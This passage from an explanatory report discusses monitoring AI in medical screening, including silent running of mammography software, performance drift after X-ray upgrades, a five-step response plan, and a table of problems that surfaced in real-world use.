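Breast screening is better placed than most programmes to do these checks, because its quality rules already require staff to track all results and detected cancers, as NHS Grampian's *Experience of mammography AI* points out. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes running Mia silently for eight months in South Birmingham and reviewing the cases where it disagreed with the human readers. Those readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer, so eight months gave only about enough cancers to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity.

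Such checks can also lead a service to delay adopting a tool. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports an evaluation in which the software's recall rate was so high and unreliable that the researchers thought it needed "a lot of fine-tuning" before routine use.

Once staff notice a change, a sensible response would be:

1. Stop relying on the software for the affected machines, and go back to human readers alone.
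2. Compare results by machine, date and software version to find the cause. Undoing an upgrade may not be an option, since Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some are irreversible.
3. Set a new threshold using recent images from the same equipment, including enough confirmed cancers to check sensitivity.
4. Review the women screened since the change. If scores fell, readers should look again at mammograms that the software helped to clear.
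5. Run the software silently with the new threshold before using its output again.

The first step requires enough human readers. A programme that has already cut its reading staff because of AI may find it hard to go back.

Mackenzie and colleagues divided responsibility among AI suppliers, X-ray manufacturers, screening units and medical physics services, and called for monitoring throughout a product's life. After scores drifted in the silent phase of AIMS, Kelly and colleagues also called for continuous monitoring. With four parties involved, a programme needs to decide in advance who tells whom about an upgrade and who can switch the software off.

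### Problems that came to light in use

| Problem | What revealed it | Could a stored-data study have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects many eye photographs | Fieldwork and the prospective study in Thailand | Partly, if the researchers had kept the ungradable photographs |
| Slow connections hold up the clinic | Watching and interviewing Thai nurses | No |
| Distant referrals put patients off | Watching and interviewing Thai nurses | No |
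| Radiologists use AI mainly for easy cases | Feedback sessions during PRAIM | No |
| An X-ray upgrade triples the AI's recall rate | Monthly recall rates for each machine in Scotland | Yes, because the data covered the upgrade and recorded the date and machine |
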